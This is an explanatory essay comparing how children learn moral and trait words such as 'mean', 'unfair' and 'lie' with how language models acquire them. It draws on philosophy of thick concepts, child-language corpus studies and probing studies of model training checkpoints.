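# How children learn words such as "mean", "fair" and "brave", and whether language models make the same errors

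## What trait words and thick moral words mean, and what counts as misusing them

Children start to call people "mean", pranks "naughty" and shares "unfair" years before they use those words as adults do. Developmental psychologists study this gap by telling children short stories and asking which word fits. Researchers now give similar stories to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which use the same words. Children learn the words around people who scold, praise and take toys away, whereas models learn them mainly from text. Comparing their mistakes requires first deciding what kind of words these are and what counts as misusing them.

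### Thick, thin and trait words

Philosophers sort evaluative words by how much they describe. "Wrong" is a thin word because a speaker who calls an act wrong condemns it but tells us little else about it. "Cruel" is a thick word, a label the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. It also expresses condemnation, but it applies only when someone suffers and someone else is willing to cause the suffering or enjoy it, so many wrong acts, such as dodging a train fare, are not cruel. It is hard to use a thick word like "cruel" without condemning the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of claiming that making fun of an insecure person is "cruel and not bad in any way for it", which sounds close to a contradiction.

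Thickness comes in degrees. FitzGerald and Goldie point out in *Thick concepts and their role in moral psychology* that "good" is thinner than "praiseworthy", which is thinner than "courageous". "Honest" is a hard case at the descriptive end of the scale, because it could be read as simply describing someone who doesn't lie or cheat. But most people who call a colleague honest mean it as praise, which is reason enough to treat the word as thick.

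A trait word names a lasting feature of a person's character, and it may or may not be thick. "Honest" is both a trait word and a thick word, while "shy" is a trait word with little evaluation in it. "Cruel" is thick whether it describes one remark or a whole person, but it names a trait only when it describes the person. "Unfair" is thick and mostly describes acts, rules and shares. "Good" becomes a trait word in "she is a good person" but stays thin. The switch between act and person is easy to miss in a word like "mean", because a single spiteful act can justify "that was mean" and still be poor evidence for "she is mean".

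### Can a speaker learn the description without the evaluation?

A thick word seems to have two parts, a description and an evaluation, and philosophers disagree about whether they can be separated. R. M. Hare thought they could. On his view, "rude" picks out a type of conduct and speakers add the disapproval, so someone who did not disapprove could still use the word neutrally, in scare quotes or with a certain tone of voice. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* retells an example from Allan Gibbard that separates the parts in the same way. Members of a tribe called the Kumi see that someone has killed an outsider in the face of danger, conclude that the act is "gopa", and then, as a second step, glory in it. A visitor who found the killing appalling could presumably still learn the word quickly.

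John McDowell argued in 1981 that an outsider who doesn't share the values behind a thick word could not apply it to exactly the same cases as insiders do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* illustrates this with the word "chaste". If "chaste" were a description plus an expression of approval, an outsider with no feeling for the sexual morality behind the word could learn the description, ignore the approval, and call chaste exactly the people whom insiders call chaste. If McDowell was right that no outsider could do this, the description alone cannot determine whom the word applies to. He meant mastery in a demanding sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as the ability to apply a word correctly to new cases and to notice one's own errors. Psychologists look for roughly the same ability in four-year-olds.

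Croom supports McDowell with counterexamples. If "courageous" meant showing strength and determination in the face of conflict, it would apply to a man who wants to read in a room full of crying babies and slaps each of them to make it stop, but nobody would call him courageous. Adding a clause that requires "appropriate" determination makes the definition evaluative again.

Anthropologists who learn other people's thick words seem to be a counterexample. FitzGerald and Goldie describe one in rural Catalonia who learns "pixapins", a contemptuous local word for weekenders from Barcelona who show the land no respect. She applies it correctly and feels no contempt. Williams, who sided with McDowell, answered such cases by saying that the anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of the evaluation. She has to see what the villagers find to despise in the weekenders, even if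 she doesn't despise them herself. That seems right, but it makes the claim much weaker than it first sounds, because a competent speaker then has to understand the evaluation but doesn't have to share it.

Other philosophers agree that the outsider would fail but deny that this makes thick words impossible to separate into description and evaluation. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyse a courageous act, roughly, as one that is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than the harm. This analysis separates evaluation from description, but the description itself mentions "goods", so anyone who doesn't know which goals are worth a risk will misapply the word. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, likewise argues that McDowell's argument fails as a general case against separating the two. On her reading, his remarks concern evaluation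 as such, not thick words in particular.

For learning, the open question is whether the things a thick word applies to have anything in common apart from the evaluation. They might share a pattern that no speaker could state, just as everything people called water was H2O long before anyone knew it. Someone who didn't share the evaluation could then learn the pattern from enough examples. Philosophers who deny that any such pattern exists call evaluative words "shapeless". They hold that the similarities people rely on when they extend "cruel" from old cases to new ones are themselves evaluative.

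A dispute from the 1980s bears on language models because they are very good at picking up patterns that nobody can state. A model is not quite McDowell's outsider, because its training data contain evaluations along with facts. Novels, advice columns and complaints to the council describe what someone did and condemn it in the same paragraph. A model that applied "cruel" perfectly would therefore not refute McDowell.

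Opinions differ on how much of a language can be learned from text. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that a language model can in principle master language about as well as a human user. Two studies bear on whether this extends to evaluative words. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word at a model's input. For each of 28 scales, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", subtracted one word's list from the other's, and averaged the results to get a direction, such as from cruel to kind. They located 301 words along these directions and compared the positions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ran from 0.3 to 0.7. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated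 this on models' middle layers with 360 words and 32 scales. The weakest correlation was above 0.3 and the strongest above 0.8. The main dimension along which the scales varied together ran from good to bad, as it does in people's ratings.

So the models do pick up a good deal of how people evaluate things. But the survey covered words such as "army" and "city", and a model could place "army" exactly where Americans place it between kind and cruel and still be unable to tell which of two soldiers acted cruelly. The risk is that it relies on a simple description that usually goes with the moral word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to name the "qualified" candidate for a job. The model may substitute whatever signals are salient and return one name, as though who is qualified were a plain fact. A model that treated "mean" this way would look for tears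 and broken toys, and its error would show only in cases where those signs don't match the right verdict.

### Outcome, intention and motive

Suppose Ben has made a tower of blocks and Mia knocks it down. The outcome is what her action brings about, whether or not she meant it. Her intention is what she was trying to do. Her motive is her reason for trying to do it, which might be duty, kindness, gain or spite. Young children can understand such a scene. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, by their third birthday children often protest when a puppet destroys someone else's property. The table lists variations in these three elements and the words an adult would most likely use.

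| What Mia does | Does the tower fall? | Did she mean to bring it down? | Motive | "Naughty", "mean" or "unfair"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips on the rug | Yes | No | None | None of them |
| Adds a block to help Ben, and her hand slips | Yes | No | Kindness | None of them |
| Kicks the tower because Ben would not play with her | Yes | Yes | Spite | Naughty, mean |
| Aims the same kick and misses | No | Yes | Spite | Naughty, mean |
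| Takes it apart for the blocks during Ben's turn | Yes | Yes | Gain | Naughty, unfair; "mean" is arguable |
| Pulls it down before it can topple onto a baby | Yes | Yes | Kindness | None of them |
| Clears it away because the teacher asked her to | Yes | Yes | Duty | None of them |

When Mia trips, she does accidental harm, meaning that she causes a bad outcome she didn't intend. The kick that misses is attempted harm, because she means to do harm but fails, and adults judge it the same way as the kick that lands. Intention and motive are harder to tell apart. When Mia rescues the baby, she intends to bring the tower down, just as she does when she kicks it. But her motive is different, so an adult would describe her in different words.

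The three words also differ in when they apply. "Naughty" is close to the thin end, since it conveys that a child has misbehaved but not much about how. "Mean" requires ill will, or at least a striking lack of concern for Ben, so adults might disagree about whether the child who only wanted the blocks was mean. "Unfair" requires a comparison with what someone was due, such as a turn, a share or a rule that binds everyone. A spiteful kick hurts Ben but doesn't obviously deny him anything he was due. If the teacher had Ben's tower cleared and left everyone else's standing, the teacher would be unfair.

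These verdicts are based on ordinary usage, and some adults would disagree with some of them. Researchers therefore need adults' answers to the same stories before they can count a child's or a model's answers as errors.

### What counts as an error

A toddler who calls every four-legged animal a "dog" is overextending the word by applying it to cases that competent adult speakers exclude. If he uses "dog" only for the family's terrier, he is underextending it, because he leaves out cases that adults include. The same terms apply to moral words. Calling Mia mean for tripping overextends "mean", just as young children overextend "lie" when they apply it to honest mistakes. A speaker who doesn't count the kick that missed as mean is underextending the word.

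Adults can settle a disagreement about "dog" by pointing, but thick words leave more room for people to disagree without either being in error. FitzGerald and Goldie give the example of nude sunbathing on a public beach, which one reasonable person calls shameful and another does not. How offensive a remark must be to count as rude depends on the company. A speaker who rejects the morality behind "chaste" may decline to use the word at all, in protest, though she understands it perfectly well. It makes sense to speak of misuse only where competent adults largely agree, as they would about Mia and the rug.

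A speaker can understand either what a word covers or the evaluation it carries, and still get the other wrong. FitzGerald and Goldie describe a toddler whose mother calls him selfish when the way he treats his baby sister annoys her. The word upsets him and he tends to stop, so he has grasped some of its evaluative force. But he then overextends it, angrily calling other children selfish whenever he dislikes how they treat him. FitzGerald and Goldie contrast him with a schoolboy who has spat in a classmate's face. When the teacher says that this was rude, the boy grins and agrees. He deliberately reverses the word's evaluation, but he knows exactly what it covers, so he would get full marks on a test that asked only which acts are rude.

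An error count also doesn't show which cases a child gets wrong. Suppose there are twenty stories about Mia and a tower, five each of accidental harm, failed attempts at harm from spite, successful harm from spite, and harmless play. Adults call Mia "mean" only in the ten spiteful stories. Lena calls her mean whenever the tower falls or the motive is spite, so she gets the five accidents wrong and scores 15. Omar calls her mean only when the motive is spite and the tower falls, so he gets the five failed attempts wrong and also scores 15. They share no errors and disagree on half the stories, because Lena treats damage as sufficient for meanness and Omar treats it as necessary.

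An error profile records which cases a speaker gets wrong and in which direction, whereas a score records only how many. Comparing a child's profile with a model's requires a measure of how often they get the same cases wrong, as well as their two scores.

### How a language model learns, and how researchers look inside

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a computer runs the network on a very large amount of text and slightly adjusts the weights after each batch to make the words or pieces that actually came next more probable. No one tells the network what "mean" means. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further towards behaviour they prefer, for instance by using example answers and ratings of the network's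 own replies. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point in training. Researchers can give the same stories to a series of checkpoints, much as a psychologist tests children at three, four and five.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a property can be read from these activations. To build one, a researcher might run several hundred stories through the model, half about accidents and half about deliberate acts, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the sum also separates stories it was not fitted on, the activations contain information about intention. The model may still not use that information in its answers. To check, researchers can change the activations and see whether the output changes. Kozlowski and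 Boutyline did this with their semantic directions and found that shifting a word along one scale also changed the model's ratings of it on others, with larger changes when the two directions were more similar.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies related methods to moral concepts and reports that models develop a separation between them during pretraining, much like the one people make. But distinguishing harm from unfairness as topics is a smaller achievement than judging whether Mia was mean.

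Most tests of models look only at the final answer. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations which mainly check for agreement with human judgements may be a poor guide to moral competence. This concern also applies when a child and a model make the same mistake, because their reasons may differ. A child might call Mia mean for tripping and breaking toys because the damage matters more to the child than anything else in the story. A model might do so because "mean" and broken toys often appear together in print. The two could then give different answers to the next story. We therefore need to ask whether a model fails where learners fail, and for similar reasons.

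## The order in which children and language models pick up moral words

Children say their first moral words before they turn two. *Generalizing across moral sub-domains* (Gill and Sommerville, 2023) cites earlier studies in which children aged 19 to 22 months used "good", "bad", "naughty" and "nice". By 30 months, children start to apply "good" and "bad" to moral matters. Before that, it is hard to know whether they mean the words morally, because "good" can also describe food. Children begin to describe other people with trait words at about age eight.

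The age at which children can infer a trait from behaviour depends heavily on the task. Children as young as four can do it if an experimenter gives them several examples of the same behaviour, contrasts a generous person with a selfish one, or asks them to match a trait to an action. A seven-year-old who describes a classmate as "the one with the red bike" instead of by a trait may still understand "mean" fairly well.

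Children may understand something of what moral words are about before they learn the words. Gill and Sommerville showed 56 infants aged 14 to 27 months an actor who either helped someone open a box or slammed its lid shut. The actor then gave two people either three cookies each or five and one. Infants who had seen her help looked at the unequal split for an average of 22.5 seconds and at the equal split for 13.5. The researchers interpret the longer looking as surprise that a helpful person was unfair. Infants who had seen her slam the lid looked at both splits for about the same time.

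A second experiment, which showed the sharing first, gave weaker results. Infants who had seen an unequal split looked longer when the actor then helped, but the overall effect of the earlier scene was not statistically significant. Gill and Sommerville also acknowledge that the infants may have noticed only whether someone gets in other people's way. In preliminary tests with infants aged 12 and 13 months, they found no link between helping and fairness, and they suggest that hearing parents say "nice" and "mean" might help to create it.

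### What children and their caretakers talk about

Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted moral words in everyday conversation to find out how moral talk develops, in *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*. They used CHILDES, a public database of transcripts of children talking with their caretakers. From its English-language recordings of North American families, they extracted 384,695 utterances by children aged one to six and 626,407 by caretakers.

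The researchers sorted the moral talk by Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, authority and subversion, loyalty and betrayal, and purity and degradation. In this theory, the first two pairs are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three are "binding" because they hold groups together. The researchers started with a dictionary of about 2,000 words linked to the five pairs.

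A dictionary search for "fair" also finds every mention of a science fair. To separate moral uses from other uses, Ramezani and colleagues converted each utterance into a list of numbers, using a program that gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings, and grouped the lists into clusters. "Is that fair enough?" ended up in a different cluster from "did you like the fair?" Next, 250 adults judged a sample of 1,371 utterances from the clusters, deciding whether each was said in a moral context and, if so, which moral concern it expressed. An utterance counted as moral if at least 75% of its judges thought so. If between 50% and 75% did, it counted only when the majority also chose the same moral concern as the dictionary.

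Each of the other utterances containing dictionary words was labelled by a vote among three labels: its cluster's label and those of the two most similar utterances in the sample. The method is imperfect, since on average about a fifth of the judged utterances in a cluster did not match the cluster's label. But it can correct the dictionary, which, for example, files "he's really not to be trusted very much" under fairness, whereas most judges chose loyalty.

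Care and harm made up more than 95% of the moral talk of one-year-olds. Talk of fairness and cheating grew steadily and passed 10% by age six. Authority reached 5% by age five, and loyalty stayed below 2% throughout. Words such as "police" and "punish" appeared at age two, but much less often than "help", "hug" and "hurt". Ramezani and colleagues conclude that moral language emerges in the order care and harm, fairness and cheating, purity, authority, loyalty, and degradation. This roughly matches the order in which laboratory studies first find these concerns in children.

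The first and last places in this order depend on what counts as moral talk. Degradation words were frequent early on, but nearly all of them were "dirty" in its physical sense, so Ramezani and colleagues placed the category last. They were less strict about "help". They give "Help Carrie wash dish" as an example of care, although a toddler who asks for help with a zip is not obviously talking about morality either.

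The dictionary also leaves out "naughty", one of the earliest moral words. The researchers found it only when they searched the rest of the transcripts for utterances that resembled the judged ones. This search turned up about 200,000 different sentences that seemed moral but contained no dictionary word, and care and harm again dominated among those spoken by children. The labels for these sentences are less reliable, because the judges had seen only sentences with dictionary words.

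Children talked more about cheating, while caretakers talked more about fairness. Children also used the negative form, as in "it's not fair", more often than the positive one. Ramezani and colleagues suppose that caretakers are trying to teach children to be fair. The children seem to be complaining. Children can also complain without moral words. They used "mine", "yours" and their negatives most often at age two, and used them in a moral sense, as in "No, that's mine", most often at age three. Caretakers can likewise teach sharing without the word "fair", as in "sweetheart one's enough".

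### What a model can learn from child-sized text

Ramezani and colleagues also asked whether a computer could learn to recognise moral matters from this speech alone. They trained simple classifiers on the moral utterances and tested them on adult writing: tweets, Reddit comments and a collection of everyday rules of thumb. Each classifier received a sentence as the average of its words' embeddings and predicted either whether people had labelled it as moral or which category they had assigned to it. There were ten categories, the good and bad halves of the five pairs, except for the Reddit comments, which had five.

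The results depend on where the word vectors came from. Some classifiers used ready-made vectors built from large amounts of other text. Others used vectors computed from CHILDES, so they learned only from child and caretaker speech. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for classifiers trained on the children's utterances with word2vec, one of the study's two methods for making vectors. The controls were trained on random CHILDES utterances that contained no dictionary words.

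| Task | Control | CHILDES vectors | Ready-made vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or not: tweets | 49.8 | 53.5 | 63.4 |
| Moral or not: rules of thumb | 49.5 | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Moral or not: Reddit | 49.8 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Which of ten categories: tweets | 10.0 | 13.1 | 30.1 |
| Which of ten categories: rules of thumb | 10.0 | 13.0 | 17.4 |
| Which of five categories: Reddit | 25.0 | 25.3 | 27.7 |

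With CHILDES alone, the improvement over chance is one to four percentage points, and on Reddit it almost disappears. Ramezani and colleagues still call the improvement remarkable for such limited input. Most of the better performance depends on vectors that contain knowledge from other sources. The weak results are partly due to the crude method, since a similar classifier trained on adults' labelled tweets, with ready-made vectors, reached only 65% at telling moral text from other text.

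At most, these classifiers had to distinguish the good half of a pair from the bad half, such as care from harm, and none had to label an act as wrong.

Other researchers have trained complete language models on child-sized amounts of text. In *Mini Minds*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) built two for a competition that limited the training text to 10 million words. The text resembled what children hear more in amount than in content, since CHILDES supplied only 5% of it, while film and television subtitles supplied 31% and the two English versions of Wikipedia 25%.

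In one of their tests, the model reads a sentence such as "Jordan will never do harm to his friends" and decides whether a trait such as "caring" fits. The smaller model, Bebeshka, got 74.1% right after extra training on the task, and the other, Zlata, got 72.0% with 15 worked examples. Proskurina and colleagues compare these scores with 53.0% for RoBERTa-large and 18.2% for GPT-3, both far larger models. They suggest that a one-word trait after a sentence resembles the short replies in transcribed conversation.

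The comparison is doubtful. The larger models' scores come from an earlier paper, and 18% on a yes-or-no question is so far below guessing that the two papers' scoring methods probably differed. Zlata also scored between 50% and 53% on its four other moral tasks. If most of the traits offered were wrong, it could have reached 72% mainly by answering "no". So these results don't show whether 10 million words are enough to teach a model trait words.

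### Single words first, combinations later

Neither study shows the order in which a model learns. Finding that order requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved throughout its training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small model whose developers publish them. They run from the untrained network to step 36,000 at intervals of 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the model's weights. By step 36,000, the model had processed about 76 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

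Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes at each checkpoint to tell apart the two sentences of a pair. In the simplest moral set, the sentences in each of the 240 pairs differ by a single word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Accuracy on this set, averaged over the model's 16 layers, was 76% at step 1,000 and later levelled off at 96%. But high accuracy only requires that the activations distinguish words like "betrayed" from words like "greeted".

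The second moral set was meant to rule this out. Its 200 pairs keep the action the same and change one or two milder words, so the moral difference should depend on the combination of words. In one pair, a girl lies to her parents "to protect" her younger brother or "to humiliate" him. In another, a man gives his last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. Average accuracy on these pairs passed 70%, the threshold Reblitz-Richardson chose for success, at about step 5,000. The step ranged from 4,000 to 7,000, depending on how the pairs were randomly split into training and test sets.

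For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson used two further probes, one for pleasant versus unpleasant adjectives and one for correct versus scrambled grammar. Reblitz-Richardson also ran a "bag-of-words" classifier on all four sets of sentences. This classifier uses only which words a sentence contains, and no information from the language model.

| What changes within a pair | Bag-of-words accuracy | Probe first reaches 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
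|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 86% | Step 1,000 | 96% |
| One pleasant or unpleasant adjective | 80% | Step 2,000 | 98% |
| Milder words that alter the moral meaning | 63% | Step 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammar | 59% | Step 6,000 | 77% |

Reblitz-Richardson notes that the probe succeeds earlier on sets that are easier to sort by vocabulary alone, and warns that the order by itself doesn't show the model moving from words to combinations. Similarly, the probe's earlier success on morality than on grammar doesn't show that a model learns right and wrong before it learns word order.

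A transfer test gives better evidence. The 200 pairs fall into four types, depending on whether the key difference is in the motive, the recipient, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. On the finished model, the probe was 85% accurate, compared with 60% for a bag-of-words classifier. During training, transfer accuracy passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. By this measure, the delay after single words is about 2,000 steps rather than 4,000.

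This rules out a probe that has only memorised particular words, but it doesn't quite show that the model combines them. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all pleasant words, while "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant. A bag-of-words classifier treats these words as unrelated symbols, but a model's activations contain a good deal of information about which words are pleasant, so a probe could carry a general preference for pleasant words from one type of pair to the next. The bread example goes against this, since being hungry is less pleasant than being wealthy. More pairs in which the pleasant word makes the act worse would give a clearer test.

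Probe accuracy on single words hardly changes after step 4,000, perhaps only because the test has become too easy. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to make a probe fail. This measure can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. Three copies of the model from step 1,000 received extra training, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated maxims such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. All three reached 74% or 75% accuracy, but the probe failed with the least noise on the copy trained on maxims.

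These results are only weak evidence that stories teach morality better than rules. Darwin's writing worked about as well as the fairy tales, and after a correction for the overall size of the activations, the gap between the fairy tales and the maxims was only just distinguishable from zero.

### How moral categories are arranged during training

Children talk about care first and about loyalty much later, but there is no reliable sign in these checkpoints that the model also acquires moral categories one after another. At step 1,000, the probe for authority classified all 16 of its test sentences correctly and the probe for care classified 14 of 16, but a difference of two sentences is too small to establish an order. By step 3,000, the probes for all the categories had reached perfect accuracy in at least one layer. If the model did learn the categories in sequence, most of that learning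 happened between checkpoints.

A companion study, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), looks at how the categories relate to one another. It adds liberty and oppression to the five pairs above, making six. A probe trained to separate sentences about harm from neutral ones, for example, defines a direction in the model's activations. The similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average similarity among the six was 0.06 in the untrained network, rose to 0.18 at step 1,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000.

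The model seems to learn something common to all the moral categories early on, and then to separate the categories slightly. This is a little like a child who first calls all misbehaviour "naughty" and later learns to say "unfair" and "mean". Six comparable probes for non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, had almost nothing in common, with an average similarity of 0.013. But what the moral categories share may not be moral, because sentences about betrayal and cruelty also carry more emotion than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson notes that a control for this is still missing.

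The categories also did not fall into the individualizing and binding groups of Moral Foundations Theory. Care was most often close to purity, which the theory puts in the other group. However, the statistical test for the two groups could not have given a significant result. There are only ten ways to divide six categories into two groups of three, so the p-value could never fall below 0.10.

Later training can rearrange the categories again. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compares models before and after post-training. Before post-training, authority was the category most distinct from ordinary social conventions, and loyalty was the least distinct. Post-training made care more distinct in one Llama model and made all five categories less distinct in one Qwen model. To test whether these directions affect what the models do, the researchers pushed the activations along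 each direction and gave the models a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, the answers shifted steadily with the strength of the push, an effect that a probe alone could not have shown.

### Do the orders match?

Children and language models seem to pick up moral words in a similar order, but almost any learner would show this pattern. Children say "bad" months before they apply it to moral matters and years before they describe people's characters. OLMo-2 distinguishes "betrayed" from "greeted" before it distinguishes a protective lie from a humiliating one. Single words occur more often than particular combinations of them, and a combination is harder to interpret if one doesn't know the words. These differences in frequency and difficulty could produce the same order in a child and a model that had nothing else in common.

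The measurements also differ in kind. The ages of first words record what children say, whereas a probe records what a researcher can detect inside a model without the model producing any text. By step 1,000, still early in its training, the model had processed about two billion tokens, well over a hundred times the 10 million words that the competition treated as child-sized.

A fairer comparison would follow the same words in children and models. Proskurina and colleagues did this for general vocabulary. They estimated when a language model acquires each of a set of words from CHILDES, and measured how far this differs, in months, from the age at which American children acquire it. Their two small models matched the children about as closely as the competition's standard models did. The study has no separate result for moral words, but the same method could test whether models also learn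 "naughty" and "nice" before "fair" and "honest". Researchers would have to compare words of similar frequency, or the result might show only that both children and models learn common words first.

Ramezani and colleagues checked whether something similar explained their results, and report that neither the age at which children typically learn the words nor the words' overall frequency accounts for the order of the categories. Fairness words, for instance, are not typically learned earlier than loyalty words. However, the study measured how often children talk about each concern. A child who shouts "it's not fair" at every bedtime adds as much to the fairness count as one who says it because she noticed that her brother got two turns. The adults who judged the transcripts decided whether a sentence belonged to a moral context, but they could not know whether anything unfair had happened.

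## "Lie": children's early use of the word for honest mistakes

"Lie" is easier to test than "mean" or "unfair", because we can list the conditions for using it. In a standard lie, the speaker says something false, believes it is false, and means to deceive the listener. In an honest mistake, the speaker also says something false, but believes it and isn't trying to deceive anyone. A child who calls an honest mistake a lie is overextending the word.

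Suppose Mia asks Ben about some biscuits. The table shows how his answer can meet some of the conditions without meeting them all.

| What Ben says | Is it false? | Does he think it is false? | Does he mean to deceive? | Would adults call it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In the shed", though he knows they are in the cupboard and wants them for himself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "In the cupboard", not knowing that his father has moved them to the shed | Yes | No | No | No |
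| "On the moon", and they both laugh | Yes | Yes | No | Usually not |
| "In the shed", to keep them for himself, not knowing that his father has moved them there | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| "I didn't take them", which is true, because he sent his brother to take them | No | No | Yes | Disputed |

### What adults count as a lie

In 1981, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay tested how three conditions affect whether adults call a statement a lie: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of conditions met and unmet, and asked how far each story contained a lie. The more conditions a story met, the more people tended to see it as a lie. The speaker's belief mattered most, then the intention to deceive, and actual falsity mattered least. Speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Hungarian also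 treat belief as the main element. Coleman and Kay concluded that "lie" has a prototype, a typical example that other cases resemble more or less closely, rather than a strict definition.

Earlier psychologists had defined lying more strictly. According to The Psychologist, Clara and William Stern, who studied lying in young children, counted a statement as a lie only if the speaker knew it was false and meant to deceive. They called a knowingly false statement made without intent to deceive, as in playful fantasy, a "pseudo-lie".

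Researchers still disagree about the fourth row of the table, where Ben tries to deceive Mia and accidentally tells the truth. *Does lying require objective falsity?*, a review of the experiments, reports that yes-or-no answers to "Did the speaker lie?" suggest that a lie need not be false. But people may answer "yes" because they imagine the scene from Ben's point of view, and Ben thinks he is lying. When the answer options discourage this, people mostly don't call accidental truths lies, but they still call deceptive false statements lies. Turri and Turri therefore regard falsity as central to the ordinary concept of lying.

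This dispute doesn't affect honest mistakes, since hardly anyone thinks a person can lie without knowing that the statement is false. Honest mistakes, unlike accidental truths, are therefore a fair test of a child's use of the word.

### What young children call a lie

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget asked children what a lie is, in interviews he published in 1932. According to MoralEdK12, a website on moral education, younger children consistently answered that lies are "naughty words", and when asked why they shouldn't lie, they could rarely say more than that it was forbidden. Some called swear words lies, and some called honest mistakes lies. Older children said that a lie is "when you deceive someone else" and that a mistake is different.

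Calling a swear word a lie is quite a different error from calling a mistake a lie. A child who calls a swear word a lie has learned that "lie" is a reproach and that it concerns speech, much as the toddler in FitzGerald and Goldie's example knew that "selfish" was a reproach before knowing what it meant. A child who calls a mistake a lie has also learned part of what the word describes, that lies are false. This child relies on falsity, the condition to which Coleman and Kay's adults gave the least weight.

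Later experiments support the idea that young children take "lie" to mean a false statement and "truth" to mean a true one (e.g. Peterson, Peterson and Seeto, 1983; Wimmer, Gruber and Perner, 1984). In *Lies and Truth*, Strichartz and Burton (1990) compared 150 nursery schoolers, preschoolers, first graders, fifth graders and adults, and concluded that prototypes for both words develop with age. Children and adults may use the same conditions but weigh them differently. Turri and Turri cite the study as evidence that falsity is central to the ordinary concept of lying. If they are right, young children's mistake is to treat falsity as the only condition.

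Children have a rudimentary understanding of lying at about three, but it is less clear when they stop calling honest mistakes lies. One reason is that many tests of children's understanding of lying can't detect this error. Bussey (1992), in *Lying and Truthfulness*, asked preschoolers with an average age of 4.9 years, second graders (7.8) and fifth graders (11.0) to identify lies and truthful statements. The preschoolers identified about 70% correctly, and the older children almost all. *Children's categorization and evaluation of different types of lies and truths*, which tested 72 children aged 4, 8 and 11 on intentionally false and true statements, likewise found that the older children labelled them more accurately. But a child who thought that "lie" simply meant "false statement" would label every deliberate lie and true statement correctly. The preschoolers' errors must therefore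 have some other source, and the older children's success doesn't show that they consider what the speaker believes. Testing that requires stories in which the speaker believes a false statement or disbelieves a true one.

In three experiments reported in *The role of perceived intention to deceive in children's and adults' concepts of lying* (Peterson, 1995), 89 children aged five to eight and 87 adults watched videos or looked at cartoons in which people said true or false things in a variety of mental states. The participants then judged what the speakers were trying to communicate.

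### Calling someone a liar without thinking them bad

Wimmer, Gruber and Perner told children about speakers who had been misled and so said something false in good faith. Many young children said that these speakers had lied, but did not think they were bad. In the study's subtitle, "realism" refers to the children's use of the word, which depended on whether the statement was true, and "moral subjectivism" refers to their judgment of the speaker, which depended on the speaker's state of mind.

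A young child might call Ben's honest mistake a lie. Ben saw his father put the biscuits in the cupboard and then went out to play. While he was away, his father moved them to the shed. Mia is hungry and Ben wants to help, so he tells her the biscuits are in the cupboard. An adult and three imaginary children might answer questions about the story as follows.

| Question | Adult | Nora | Sam | Ivy |
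|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Ben think the biscuits are? | Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard | Shed |
| Was he trying to trick Mia? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Did he tell a lie? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was he naughty? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Nora is the child Wimmer and his colleagues described. She knows that Ben made a mistake and doesn't blame him for it, so her moral judgment is sound, but she uses "lie" for any false statement. Sam also understands what Ben was thinking but blames him anyway. He may believe that it is wrong to say anything false, or he may have reasoned from "Ben lied" and "lying is naughty" to the wrong conclusion that Ben was naughty. Ivy doesn't realise that Ben is mistaken. She thinks he knows where the biscuits are and is sending Mia to the wrong place. If that were true, an adult would also say that he lied, so Ivy may understand the word correctly.

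A researcher who asked the children only whether Ben lied would mark all three wrong. If the only question were whether he was naughty, Nora would pass and the researcher would not find out how she uses "lie". A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions for language models, has the same problem. It needs separate questions about the word and the moral verdict, and a check on whether the model has understood what the speaker believes.

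Even separate questions can mislead if a child has to choose between "lie" and "truth", because neither word describes what Ben said well. Nora might pick "lie" only because the biscuits weren't in the cupboard. Offering "mistake" as a third answer would show whether she thinks a mistake is a lie or was just choosing the better of two poor answers.

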